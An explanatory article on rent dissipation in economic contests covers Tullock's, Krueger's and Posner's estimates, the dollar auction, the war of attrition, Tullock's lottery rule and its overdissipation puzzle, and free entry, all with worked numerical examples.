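# Rent dissipation: how much of a contested prize rivals spend on winning it

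## What a contest is and how the loss is measured

Rent dissipation is the loss that occurs when rivals use up resources competing for something that only one of them can have. Economists call that thing a rent, or a prize. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, describe a rent as a privileged benefit, and the standard example is the extra profit of a monopoly. Suppose a government will grant one firm the sole right to import sugar. Several firms hire lobbyists and lawyers and send their managers to court ministers. Only one firm gets the right, but the others have paid too, and the hours the lobbyists spent can no longer be put to another use. The economist Gordon Tullock drew attention to this loss in 1967, and much of the work since then has been about how large it is.

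Two rivals, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100 to either of them. If they could trust each other, they would spend nothing and toss a coin, and each would get 50 on average. But if B spends nothing, A can win the whole prize by spending very little, and B knows this. In theory, their combined spending can range from almost nothing to the full 100, depending on the rule that picks the winner.

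The same question arises when an AI agent needs something that others also want, such as a contract or a block of computing time, to reach its goal. The agent may have to spend some of its resources on winning or keeping it, and contest theory offers a way to estimate how much.

### The parts of a contest

The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as a situation in which several agents compete for a prize through costly actions. This deliberately broad definition covers elections, in which candidates campaign for office, and inheritance lawsuits, in which the parties spend mostly on lawyers to win the estate. It also covers wars, patent races and football leagues.

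In a contest, unlike an ordinary purchase, the losers pay too. Economists call this spending sunk, which Konrad explains in *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests* as meaning that a player cannot recover it, whether they win or lose. Someone who fails to buy a painting at an auction keeps their money, but a firm that fails to get the sugar licence has already spent money trying to win it.

The basic model also assumes that spending does not change the size of the prize. This is sometimes a poor assumption. Firms racing for a patent may produce a better drug because they tried harder, in which case part of their spending is not wasted. Lobbying over the sugar licence does not produce more sugar, and from here on "prize" means a fixed value of this kind, which the rivals' efforts do not increase.

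A contest also needs a rule that turns spending into results, which economists call the contest success function. It gives each rival's chance of winning based on what every rival has spent. If the prize can be divided, the same number can represent a rival's share of it. If A spends 30 and B spends 20, A has a 60% chance of winning under a lottery rule, in which a rival's chance equals its share of total spending. Under a rule that gives the prize to the highest spender, A is certain to win.

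In *The theory of contests*, Corchón defines a contestant's payoff as the chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of the effort. This treats contestants as risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages and value a 60% chance of 100 at exactly 60. In the lottery, A's expected gain is 60 − 30 = 30, and B's is 40 − 20 = 20.

To predict spending, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no rival can gain by changing only its own. Spending 30 and 20 is not an equilibrium, because B could raise its expected gain from 20 to about 20.5 by spending 25 instead. Spending 25 each is an equilibrium, because each rival expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25 and would expect only about 24.4 if it alone switched to 20, or 24.5 if it alone switched to 30.

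When the highest spender wins, no pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium. If A spends less than 100, B can win by spending slightly more. If A spends 100, B does best to spend nothing, but then A could have won the prize with a penny. Some economists concluded that such a contest has no equilibrium, but Hillman and Samet (1987) showed in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* that it has one in mixed strategies. Each rival draws its spending at random from a specific distribution, so the other cannot predict the amount and spend just above it.

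For two rivals and a prize of 100, the distribution makes every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. If B draws its spending this way and A spends 30, A wins the prize 30% of the time, which brings in 30 on average and leaves an expected gain of zero. The same holds if A spends 70 or any other amount in the range. A therefore has no reason to prefer one amount to another, and drawing at random is as good as anything else it could do.

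### Spending and gains

The dissipation rate is total spending by all rivals divided by the value of the prize. In the lottery above, the rivals spend 25 + 25 = 50, so the rate is 50%. When the highest spender wins, each rival spends 50 on average and the rate is 100%, which economists call full dissipation.

A short piece of bookkeeping connects this rate to what the rivals gain, and most later results lean on it. Write V for the value of the prize, p for a rival's chance of winning, x for its average spending and G for its expected gain. Then

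G(A) = p(A) × V − x(A)

G(B) = p(B) × V − x(B)

Now add the two lines. Somebody always gets the prize, so the two chances sum to 1 and the prize enters the total exactly once:

G(A) + G(B) = V − [x(A) + x(B)]

Total expected spending equals the prize minus the sum of the rivals' expected gains, whether there are two rivals or ten. In the two-rival lottery, each rival's expected gain is 25, so total expected spending is 100 − 50 = 50. Under the highest-spender rule, the expected gains are zero, so total expected spending is 100 − 0 = 100. Full dissipation therefore means that the rivals, taken together, gain nothing on average.

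The identity holds for any spending, sensible or foolish. In equilibrium, no rival expects a loss, because each can avoid one by spending nothing. From this, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that expected spending in a two-player contest of Tullock's type can never exceed the prize. They were responding to a series of calculations in which it did, and had circulated an earlier version under the title "No, Virginia, There is No Overdissipation of Rents". If someone forecasts that A and B will spend 75 each, the identity shows that they would lose 50 between them, and either would do better to spend nothing. Baye and colleagues point out that the argument also holds for other success functions, as long as the two chances of winning always sum to 1.

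The identity also makes total effort easier to calculate. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) study contests that consist of many battles, such as a tug-of-war in which a player must pull a set number of wins ahead. Such a contest can in principle go on for ever, so adding up the effort along every possible course would be impractical. They instead calculate the total by taking the prize and subtracting what the two players expect to gain at the outset.

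In *Search Contests* (2026), players pay for one random draw after another, and each stops at the first draw that clears a threshold. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and each draw costs 1. In equilibrium, a draw clears the threshold 2% of the time, and by symmetry a player who stops has an even chance of winning. A draw is therefore worth 2% × 50% × 100 = 1, exactly its price. Each player makes 50 draws on average, so the two spend an average of 100 between them and neither expects to gain anything. Unlike players in a contest that the highest spender wins, these players don't randomise over how much to spend. Dissipation is still full because competition has pushed their expected gain to zero.

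One condition of the identity is that somebody always receives the prize. Hillman and Samet consider a highest-spender contest with a minimum entry stake, in which nobody receives the prize if nobody enters. With two rivals, a prize of 100 and a minimum of 20, each rival stays out with a probability of 20%, so both stay out 4% of the time. The prize is then worth 96 on average rather than 100, and the rivals also spend 96 on average. Hillman and Samet call this full dissipation, measuring spending against the expected prize, but the choice of label is a matter of taste.

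Another condition is that the rivals value the prize equally. If it is worth 100 to A and 60 to B, V has to be the prize's average value to whoever wins it. If the rivals are cautious rather than risk neutral, the sums in money are the same, but the rivals want some average gain in return for the gamble, so competition no longer drives that gain to zero.

### Reading a dissipation rate

These results concern averages, and a single contest can differ widely from the average. Under the highest-spender rule, A and B must draw their spending at random. If A draws 80 and B draws 65, they spend 145 on a prize of 100, leaving A 20 ahead and B 65 behind. If A draws 10 and B draws 15, B wins the prize and comes out 85 ahead. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculate in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that the total exceeds the prize half the time with two rivals, and that this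 share falls towards 44% as the number of rivals grows without limit.

So rivals can spend 145 on a prize of 100 without making a mistake. Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, distinguish the expected rate of dissipation, which is the average share of the prize spent, from the expected incidence of overdissipation, which is how often spending exceeds the prize. In their version of the highest-spender contest, with a prize of 13 points and bids in whole points, equilibrium spending averages 92% of the prize but exceeds it in 39% of rounds.

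The lottery is different because in equilibrium both rivals spend 25 every time. If they spent 35 each, their total of 70 would be well above the equilibrium total of 50 but still 30 less than the prize. From here on, "overspending" means spending more than the equilibrium prediction, whether or not the total exceeds the prize.

The loss to society also depends on where the money goes. Hillman and Long explain this with theft, which Tullock had put beside tariffs and monopolies in the title of his 1967 paper. Would-be thieves put time and tools into planning before anyone knows which of them will succeed. That effort is the loss to society, because the theft itself only transfers money from one person to another.

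People confuse the size of a bribe with its cost to society for the same reason. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Amount of Bribery and the Cost of Bribery Are Not the Same* (2015) gives the example of two firms competing for a government contract, where the slightly less efficient firm wins by paying a huge bribe. The cost to society is far smaller than the bribe. In the running example, suppose A gets the prize by paying an official 60. A is 60 poorer, just as if it had spent 60 on lobbyists, but the official is 60 richer, and little is wasted apart from the trouble of arranging the payment and the loss from using a somewhat worse contractor.

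That is only partly reassuring, because a job that brings in 60 in bribes is itself a prize that people will compete for. Hillman and Long describe bureaucracies in which junior officials pass part of their bribes up to their superiors, which makes posts at every level worth competing for. Hillman and Katz (1987) had analysed the problem thirty years earlier in *Hierarchical Structure and The Social Costs of Bribes and Transfers*. If candidates for the official's post spend 60 on exams, favours and waiting, the waste that the bribe seemed to avoid occurs in the contest for the post instead.

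The dissipation rate measures how much of the prize's value rivals spend trying to win it, regardless of who receives that spending. It can overstate the waste to society, because some of the spending is a transfer to other people and some of the effort is useful in itself. Corchón remarks that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might well subsidise a research contest.

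The last confusion is between the prize and the purse, meaning the amount each contestant has available to spend. It is probably the most misleading one for anyone asking how much a particular agent spends on contests. In the experiment by Potters and colleagues, each student received 15 points per round to compete for a prize of 13. In the highest-spender version, the equilibrium bid averages 6, so two students together spend 12 points, or the 92% of the prize mentioned above, but each spends an average of only 40% of their purse. In the lottery version, the equilibrium bid is 3, so the two bids together equal 46% of the prize, and each student spends 20% of their purse.

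In the highest-spender version, a student starts with 15, spends 6 (40%) and wins 13 half the time. The student therefore ends with 15.5 on average, slightly more than at the start. Even when dissipation is complete, a rival breaks even on average.

The share of its resources that an agent can lose in a contest depends on how much of them is at stake. If A owns 10,000 and competes once for a prize of 100, full dissipation costs A an average of 50, or 0.5% of its funds, before counting any winnings. If rivals could capture everything A owns, the same dissipation rate would be far more serious. Converting a dissipation rate into a share of an agent's resources therefore also requires knowing what fraction of those resources rivals could capture.

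## 1967 to 1975: Economists and biologists both predict full dissipation

In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly was costing the United States about 0.1% of its gross national product. He counted only the loss from purchases that customers gave up because of monopoly prices. Harberger treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid to the monopolist as a transfer, which leaves the country as a whole no poorer. Most other economists' estimates of the harm from monopolies and tariffs were similarly small.

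Gordon Tullock began *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008) with Robert Mundell's 1962 warning that people would conclude economics no longer mattered unless someone re-examined the theory behind low estimates of welfare losses. As Charles Rowley recounts in his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), Tullock returned to the monopoly profit that Harberger had left out of his estimate. Firms will spend resources to get that profit. If they spend as much as it is worth, all of it should be counted as a cost of monopoly, along with the lost purchases.

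Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it first spends $99 on driving out its competitors. The firm will spend the $99, and proper accounts will then show a gain of only $1, so anyone looking for monopoly in the accounts could miss a large cost. But the example assumes the $99. If the firm could have driven out its competitors for $10, it would have spent $10, and nothing in the example pushes the price of winning up towards the value of the prize.

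Tullock's comparison with theft also included the victims' spending on locks. Consumers might likewise spend money to block a monopoly, and that spending is a cost too. In *The Cost of Transfers* (1971), Tullock applied the point to charity, government redistribution and war.

Three journals rejected Tullock's paper, the first and third as wrong and the second as common knowledge. The first journal's referee also advised him to take out the part on theft. The *Western Economic Journal* then accepted the paper and added "Theft" to the title.

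### Krueger's and Posner's estimates

Anne Krueger named rent seeking in 1974 and was among the first to quantify it. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, she studied countries where firms needed a government licence to import goods. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could gain by building a plant it did not need. Where they divided licences among all applicants, too many small importers entered the business. Where they used their own judgement, businessmen travelled to the capital or hired officials' relatives.

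Krueger estimated India's rents in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income. Import licences accounted for 10.3 billion of this, and most of the rest came from goods under price or distribution controls, such as steel, cement and cars. A government committee had reported that import licences were worth between 100% and 500% of their face value, but Krueger cautiously valued them at 75% of the value of that year's imports.

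Krueger had 1968 prices for a sample covering about a tenth of Turkey's imports. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. With a normal markup of 50%, they would have sold for about 2,164 million. Krueger attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the import licences, which made the licences worth about 2.6 times the goods' cost on arrival. Imports amounted to 6% of national income, so she estimated the value of all import licences at about 15% of GNP (2.6 × 6%).

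Both calculations estimate the value of the prize and leave out the time, travel and factory space that people used up in getting a licence. To infer a loss from that value, Krueger used a model in which people move freely between farming and the import trade.

Suppose a farm worker earns 10, importers take in 1,000 for their services, and 40 people are enough to do the work. Those 40 would earn 25 each, so others leave the farms to try for a licence. They keep coming until 100 people share the 1,000 and earn an average of 10. The rent is 1,000 − 40 × 10 = 600, and the 60 surplus people could have grown food worth 60 × 10 = 600. The loss equals the rent because people keep entering until it does. (Krueger notes that the match is exact only if the last worker to leave the farms would have produced as much as the first.)

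Krueger wrote that her figures measure the loss "if one believes that there is competition for the rents", and she thought it difficult or impossible to observe how competitive rent seeking was. Later writers sometimes dropped this condition. In *Corruption and the history of development economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), Tyler Cowen objected to articles that presented her 7.3% as the amount of rent seeking when it was only an upper bound, although he mistakenly gave the figure as Turkey's rather than India's. The figure is an upper bound as long as nobody enters a contest expecting a net loss.

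Assuming full dissipation can produce very large estimates. In *Rent Seeking in India*, Mohammad and Whalley (1984) counted the rents created by controls on foreign trade, capital, goods and labour, assumed that the cost of rent seeking equalled their value, and estimated that cost at 30–45% of India's GNP for 1980–81. If rivals had spent a fifth of the rents' value, the loss would have been 6–9% of GNP.

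In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), published in a journal the following year, the legal scholar Richard Posner explicitly assumed that competition to become a monopolist drives the expected profit from trying to zero. If ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000. The winner comes out far ahead, but the ten together have spent $1 million. Posner thought earlier researchers might have missed this cost because most of it lies in failed attempts, such as unsuccessful lobbying campaigns.

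He used the assumption to estimate the social cost of price rises. Existing studies put regulated American air fares 66% above the competitive level on average. From this he calculated a social cost of about 20% of the industry's revenue. Two thirds of that cost was the extra profit that airlines had supposedly spent competing for it. For regulated industries as a whole, he estimated a cost of roughly 1.7% of GNP.

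Posner defended the zero-profit assumption by arguing that anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence, and that the assumption is standard in economics and reasonable "pending better evidence than we have". His one piece of evidence was that regulated airlines earned no more than normal profits despite their high fares, apparently because they spent the difference on better service. This fits full dissipation, but it also fits Harvey Leibenstein's 1966 explanation of low monopoly profits, that firms sheltered from competition let their costs rise through slack management. Posner also accepted that passengers benefited somewhat from the better service, so not all of the spending was wasted.

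He also did not derive the $100,000 from any rule for picking the winner. Under a lottery rule, a firm whose nine rivals each spent $100,000 would do best to spend only about $49,000. In the 1980s, economists worked out formally how the entry of more firms would make up the difference.

Hillman and Long describe complete dissipation as an assumption that Tullock, Krueger and Posner all made. Hillman and Ursprung (2016) explain in *Where are the Rent Seekers?* that governments have little reason to publish data on contests for the privileges they hand out, so researchers used this assumption to infer the spending from the value of the prize.

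### The dollar auction

In the same years, Martin Shubik described a party game in which two people could use up a prize without any newcomers. In the game, which Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, presented as a paradox, an auctioneer offers a dollar to the highest bidder and bids rise in steps of five cents. The catch is that losing bidders also pay what they bid. (In some versions only the two highest bidders pay.)

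Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid $1. As Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains, A will lose 95 cents by quitting but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05. A therefore raises, and B, now in the same position, raises too. Shubik recommended playing with a large crowd at a party, when spirits are high and people are slow to start calculating.

The reasoning works at any price, because the money already bid is gone whether or not A raises. Raising costs A another 10 cents and wins a dollar if B gives up, so it is worth doing only if the chance that B gives up is at least one in ten.

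Shubik doubted that the game had a neat solution and conjectured that rational bidders would pay more than a dollar on average. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, solved it in its original form and found no equilibrium in which bidders pay that much. In the equilibrium that uses up the whole dollar, two bidders keep outbidding each other, and whoever is behind quits with a probability of 10% at each turn. A raise then costs 10 cents and has a 10% chance of winning 100 cents, so it is worth exactly what it costs and neither bidder has a reason to change strategy.

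Although the bidders' payments average one dollar in total, some auctions bring in more. With two bidders, the second responds to the opening five-cent bid 95% of the time, and from then on the bidder who is behind raises 90% of the time. Their payments therefore add up to more than a dollar in 37% of auctions, and the winner alone pays more than a dollar in 13%. Someone who runs the game a few times could easily see a dollar sell for $1.20 even if everyone is playing the equilibrium. If auctioneers regularly make a profit, as classroom accounts suggest, the equilibrium doesn't explain it.

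The game also has equilibria in which bidders spend less. If everyone expects a second bid to start a full bidding war, nobody makes one, and the opening bidder gets the dollar for five cents. The dissipation rate can be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how likely a second bidder is to enter. With three bidders, Ødegaard and Zheng also found equilibria in which the one in last place keeps jumping into the lead, and all three can have a positive expected profit.

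Earlier solutions by Barry O'Neill in 1986 and Wolfgang Leininger in 1989 had changed the rules by giving all bidders the same limited budget, so one can reason backwards from the highest bid they can afford. Suppose A and B each have $2.50 and can raise by as many steps as they like.

- Nobody can top a bid of $2.50. Someone who has already bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to get there and collect the dollar, so a rival who has bid less should give up on seeing a bid of $1.55.
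- Someone who has already bid 60 cents would, in turn, pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55. The first bidder should therefore open with 60 cents, and the other should stay out.

There is no escalation, but the amount spent varies erratically with the budget. By the same reasoning, the opening bid is 95 cents if each bidder has $1.90 and five cents if each has $1.95. Real bidders rarely know each other's limits to the nearest five cents, so the result is a weak guide to how much they would spend. Leininger also tried removing the minimum raise, which lets bidders keep topping each other by ever smaller amounts while the price hardly moves.

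### The war of attrition

The biologist John Maynard Smith also predicted full dissipation, but he started from animal conflicts. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) considers animals that settle a dispute by displaying at each other, without physical contact, until one leaves. The animal that stays longer wins, but both use up energy and miss other opportunities while they display. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

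Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each animal loses 1 for every minute it stays. A fixed staying time is unstable, just as a fixed amount of spending is when the highest spender wins. If every animal stayed 30 minutes, one that stayed 31 would win every contest.

Staying times therefore have to vary, and a comparison of one minute's cost with one minute's prospects shows how. Write V for the prize, c for the running cost per minute and h for the rival's quitting rate, which is the chance that it leaves in the next minute if it is still there. Staying one more minute costs c and wins V with probability h. (Strictly, the argument needs very short intervals rather than minutes.) If h × V were always greater than c, an animal would never want to leave, and if it were always smaller, the animal would leave immediately. It is indifferent between leaving now and leaving later only if

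h × V = c, or h = c / V

With the numbers above, the rival quits at a rate of 1% per minute. This rate stays constant because the prize and the cost of another minute don't change, and nobody can recover the time already spent. A constant quitting rate gives an exponential distribution, in which the chance that the rival is willing to stay longer than t minutes is e^(−ct/V). That chance is 61% for 50 minutes and 37% for 100 minutes.

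Each animal is prepared to stay for 100 minutes on average, but both stop spending as soon as one leaves. Each quits at a rate of 1% per minute, so the contest ends at a rate of 2% per minute and lasts 50 minutes on average. Each animal therefore spends 50 on average, for a total of 100 rather than 200. Each also wins half the time, so its expected gain is 50 − 50 = 0.

The dollar auction with two bidders is much the same contest played in five-cent steps. In the animal version, total costs exceed the prize in the 37% of contests that last more than 50 minutes. In the 14% of contests that last more than 100 minutes, even the winner would have done better to leave at the start.

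Every staying time earns zero against this population, so mutants with some other habit do as well against it as its own members do. To explain why such mutants don't gradually spread, Maynard Smith compared how the two types do when they meet a mutant. Animals that vary their staying time do better against a mutant with a fixed staying time than another such mutant does, whatever that time is. The difference is smallest, at 19 points per contest, for mutants that stay about 69 minutes. He called a strategy that can resist every rare mutant in this way evolutionarily stable.

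The model also implies that contests should vary widely in length and that an animal should not reveal how long it will stay, because a rival could use that information. Maynard Smith cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish that agreed rather well with both predictions. The fights varied widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end. These findings support the model's account of behaviour, but nobody had compared what the fish expended in fighting with the value of winning.

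Maynard Smith argued that the prize in a contest is only the advantage of winning over losing. This explained why full dissipation need not starve a species whose members fight over food. The loser can look for food elsewhere, so the prize is the energy it takes to find a similar item, not all the energy in the food. Suppose two birds want a territory worth 100 and the loser can settle in one worth 80. The prize is 20, so under full dissipation each bird spends 10 on average. The pair still end up with 100 + 80 − 20 = 160 between them.

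### Unequal roles and more rivals

The result depends on the two contestants behaving alike. Maynard Smith showed that if they can see a difference between them, such as which bird arrived first, they can settle the contest without a fight. The rule "stay if you were first, leave if you were second" is stable as long as the first arrival would hold out for longer than the prize is worth if the second stayed. It works even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. Since each bird is first half the time, both average 50 and spend nothing.

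Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, found all the equilibria for two players. In one family of them, one player may give up immediately, and otherwise both quit at random as before. If B gives up at the start with a probability of 40%, A expects to gain 40 and B expects to gain nothing, so total spending averages 60. The dissipation rate can therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%, and it is 100% when nothing marks out either player as the one who should back down.

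Adding rivals changes less than one might expect. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) studied firms that compete for a limited number of prizes, where each firm knows only its own value for winning. In one version, a firm stops paying when it drops out, as when companies compete in a market with room for only a few. In this version, the firms with the lowest values drop out immediately, leaving one more firm than there are prizes. With ten firms and one prize, eight leave at once and two keep competing.

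With three firms left, the one closest to quitting can win only if both of the others quit first. Over a very short interval, the chance of that is negligible but the cost of waiting is not, so the firm leaves immediately. But if firms keep paying after they give up, as when every company in an industry loses money until they all agree on a technical standard, how long a firm holds out doesn't depend on how many rivals it has.

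Krueger and Posner got full dissipation by assuming free entry, so that people keep joining the contest while there is still something to gain. Their arguments don't determine how much firms would spend if only two could apply for a licence. Maynard Smith got the same result with only two animals, because either can beat a predictable rival by staying slightly longer. The all-pay auction, which economists solved in 1987, also leads to full dissipation with two rivals, for a similar reason.

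Krueger concluded that governments could generally prevent the loss only by restricting entry. Cutting ten licence seekers to two could well save resources if newcomers use up the prize. But keeping others out of a war of attrition between two evenly matched rivals saves nothing, because the two together already spend an average of 100 on a prize of 100.

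## 1980 to 1985: Tullock's lottery contest and partial dissipation

Krueger and Posner had no rule linking spending to the chance of winning. Tullock supplied one in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2001). He opened by disagreeing with most of the other papers in the volume, which assumed that rivals spend the whole rent. He wrote that they need not, because the average and marginal costs of competing can differ. Cornes and Hartley (2002) recall in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that he also thought full dissipation could "explain too much", since spending in some real cases seemed to fall well short of the rent.

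The simplest version of his rule is the plain lottery. A later paper in Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* compares it to drawing one ticket from a hat after rivals have bought as many as they like. The general rule raises each rival's spending to a power r before working out the shares. With n rivals, the chance of rival i is

p(i) = x(i)^r / [x(1)^r + x(2)^r + … + x(n)^r]

The exponent r measures how decisive a lead in spending is. If A spends 30 and B spends 20, A's chance of winning is 55% when r is 1/2, 60% when r is 1 (the plain lottery), 69% when r is 2, and 77% when r is 3. As r grows without limit, the highest spender's chance of winning approaches 100%.

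Sorokin and Matros (2026) note in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that Tullock had in mind a conflict between two parties, such as a court trial. Economists have since applied the rule to lobbying, elections and research races.

### How much each rival spends

Take one rival who spends x and wins a prize worth V with probability p. Its expected gain is pV − x, so it should keep spending as long as another unit brings in more than it costs. Write y for the other rivals' combined score, meaning the sum of their spending after raising each amount to the power r. Then p = x^r / (x^r + y), and differentiating gives

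dp/dx = r × x^(r−1) × y / (x^r + y)² = r × p × (1 − p) / x

At the best positive amount, the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, so V × dp/dx = 1. Rearranging,

x = r × p × (1 − p) × V

If the rivals are alike and all spend the same, each wins with probability 1/n. Putting this into the last line gives each rival's spending, and multiplying by n gives the total:

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

total spending = r(n − 1)V / n

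dissipation rate = r(n − 1) / n

For two rivals with r = 1 and a prize of 100, the formula gives spending of 25 each, or 50 in total. Ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and a hundred rivals spend 99 in total.

To see why two rivals stop at 25, suppose B has spent 25 and A is deciding how much to spend. A's first unit raises its chance of winning from zero to 3.8%, which is worth 3.8. The tenth unit adds 2.1 percentage points, the 25th adds 1.02 and the 26th only 0.98. Since each unit costs 1, A stops after the 25th. That unit brings in barely more than it costs, but the earlier ones brought in much more, and A keeps the difference. This is the gap between average and marginal cost that Tullock mentioned at the start of his paper.

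The gap is much smaller with ten rivals. The other nine have spent 81, so A's first unit buys only a 1.2% chance and its ninth buys 1.01%. A holds such a small share of the tickets that each one adds nearly the same chance of winning. Hardly any unit brings in much more than it costs, so A's expected gain is only 1.

When r is 1 or less, each extra unit of spending raises a rival's chance of winning by less than the one before. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) notes that the equilibrium is then unique, even if rivals can randomize their spending.

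Under Tullock's rule, the more the leader spends, the less the follower gains from spending another unit. Suppose r is 1 and B has spent 20. Another unit raises B's chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points if A has spent 40, but by only 0.9 if A has spent 60. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression and show that it occurs for every value of r. They argue that some real contests work the other way. In a patent race with weak legal protection, for instance, the leader's discoveries leak out and make the follower's research more productive. Under an alternative rule that allows for both cases, they find that rivals spend most when suppression is moderate. Tullock's formula therefore gives the dissipation rate for one plausible family of rules, and two rivals could spend more or less than 50% of the prize under another.

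### Losses above 100%

Tullock's *Long-Run Equilibrium and Total Expenditures* (1984, reprinted in 1988) reproduces the two tables that caused most of the trouble. They list each rival's spending and the total for different values of n and r. The formula gives these dissipation rates:

| r | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 10 rivals | Limit with very many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25% | 33% | 45% | 50% |
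| 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 135% | 150% |
| 2 | 100% | 133% | 180% | 200% |
| 3 | 150% | 200% | 270% | 300% |

According to Lockard and Tullock (2001) in *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, Tullock came across the problem by accident and asked a former research assistant, William Hunter, to work out some examples. The *Journal of Political Economy* rejected the resulting paper on the ground that a competitive market could not possibly produce such results. Baye and colleagues quote Tullock's later remark that he had astonished himself.

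The journal was right about the figures above 100%. With two rivals and r = 3, the formula has each rival spending 75. This cannot be an equilibrium, because each would lose 25 on average and could avoid the loss by quitting.

The algebra goes wrong because it compares 75 only with nearby amounts. If B spends 75, A loses 25 on average by spending 75 and slightly more by spending 70 or 80, so 75 is the best choice within that range. But A would lose only about 10 by spending 10, and nothing by staying out.

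The general condition follows from the expected gain at the formula's solution:

V/n − r(n − 1)V/n² = [n − r(n − 1)] × V / n²

This is zero or more only if r ≤ n/(n − 1). The limit is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten, and it falls towards 1 as the number of rivals grows. This limit rules out exactly the entries above 100% in the table.

When r is within the limit, A cannot do better by departing from the solution. If r is 1 or less, A's expected gain has a single peak as its spending rises. If r is between 1 and the limit, the first few units of spending raise A's chance of winning so little that its expected gain dips below zero before climbing to its peak. A therefore only has to compare spending the amount at the peak with staying out, and staying out is no better.

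*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) contains a short proof that also covers unequal rivals. A rival with chance p of winning who spends the best positive amount, x = r × p × (1 − p) × V, gains pV × [1 − r(1 − p)], which is negative unless p is at least (r − 1)/r. When r is 3, a rival needs at least a two-thirds chance of winning to avoid a loss, and two rivals can't both have that. If r is above 2 for everyone, each active rival needs a chance above one half, so at most one can be active. But a lone rival would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the others would then want to return.

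Tullock acknowledged in 1984 that his figures above 100% might come from a failure of the second-order conditions, which check that a solution is a peak rather than a trough. Baye and colleagues show that this explanation was slightly off. The symmetric solution meets those conditions for every r, but when it gives a figure above 100%, a player would do better by spending nothing.

Tullock did not think this settled the matter. If everyone sees that spending 75 loses money and stays out, a single entrant could win the prize for a penny, so someone should enter after all. He compared this circular reasoning to the liar paradox. Over the following years he criticized one proposed solution after another in short papers such as "Back to the Bog" and "Still Somewhat Muddy". When MBA students playing in pairs with r = 3 did not spend more than the prize on average, he concluded that they did not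 understand the game. As late as 2001, Lockard and Tullock wrote that equilibrium spending might be much less than the prize or much more. They believed that a logical solution existed but did not know what it was.

By then Baye and colleagues had published the solution, in which the rivals randomise, as they do when the highest spender wins. When r is at or above the limit and all rivals follow the same strategy, each expects to gain exactly nothing. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) sets this out for any number of rivals. Every entry above 100% in the table should therefore be 100%. Tullock was wrong about "much more" as a claim about equilibrium, though people can miscalculate. He was right about "much less", and the entries in his table at or below 100% are still correct.

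### Free entry

Tullock took the number of rivals as given. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, objected that this left out the most important step. If the government decides how many firms may compete for a monopoly, firms will spend money to influence that decision, so the question of how much they waste also arises before the contest begins.

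Corcoran (1984), in *Long-run equilibrium and total expenditures in rent-seeking*, had already added entry to the model. In his version, firms keep joining until the expected profit is zero, and by then their total spending equals the prize. Setting the expected gain above to zero gives the number of firms at which this happens:

n = r / (r − 1)

When r is 1.5, three firms spend 33.3 each. When r is 1.25, five firms spend 20 each. The total is 100 in both cases.

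This changed the policy advice. Tullock had recommended limiting the number of rivals and making it more expensive to improve one's chances, which in his model means lowering r. Corcoran agreed with limiting the number but found that lowering r fails in the long run unless the government also restricts entry. Cutting r from 1.5 to 1.25 reduces the total spending of three firms from 100 to 83. The contest is then profitable, so two more firms join and total spending returns to 100.

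Higgins and colleagues pointed out that the zero-profit result makes sense only if r is between 1 and 2. Above 2, even two firms would lose money at the formula's solution. At 1 or below, the expected gain shrinks as firms join but never reaches zero, so entry never stops.

Even when r is between 1 and 2, firms may stop joining before the profit is gone. Suppose r is 1.25 and three firms each spend 27.8 and gain 5.6. If they keep spending that much, a fourth firm that joins loses money whatever it spends. Spending 10, for instance, buys it only an 8.5% chance of winning. It can profit only if the others spend less. If all four settled on the new equilibrium of 23.4 each, they would each gain 1.6.

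Corcoran and Karels (1985), in *Efficient rents 1 rent-seeking behavior in the long-run*, studied two kinds of entry for r above 1. Under "hit and run" competition, a firm joins only if it expects an immediate profit. Various numbers of incumbents can then be stable, and their spending uses up most of the prize but not all of it. Under "hardball" competition, a newcomer accepts losses at first to force the incumbents to cut back, and spending uses up nearly all of the prize. If three firms spend a total of 83 on a prize of 100, the total can therefore stay there or rise toward 100, depending on whether outsiders can afford to lose money for a while.

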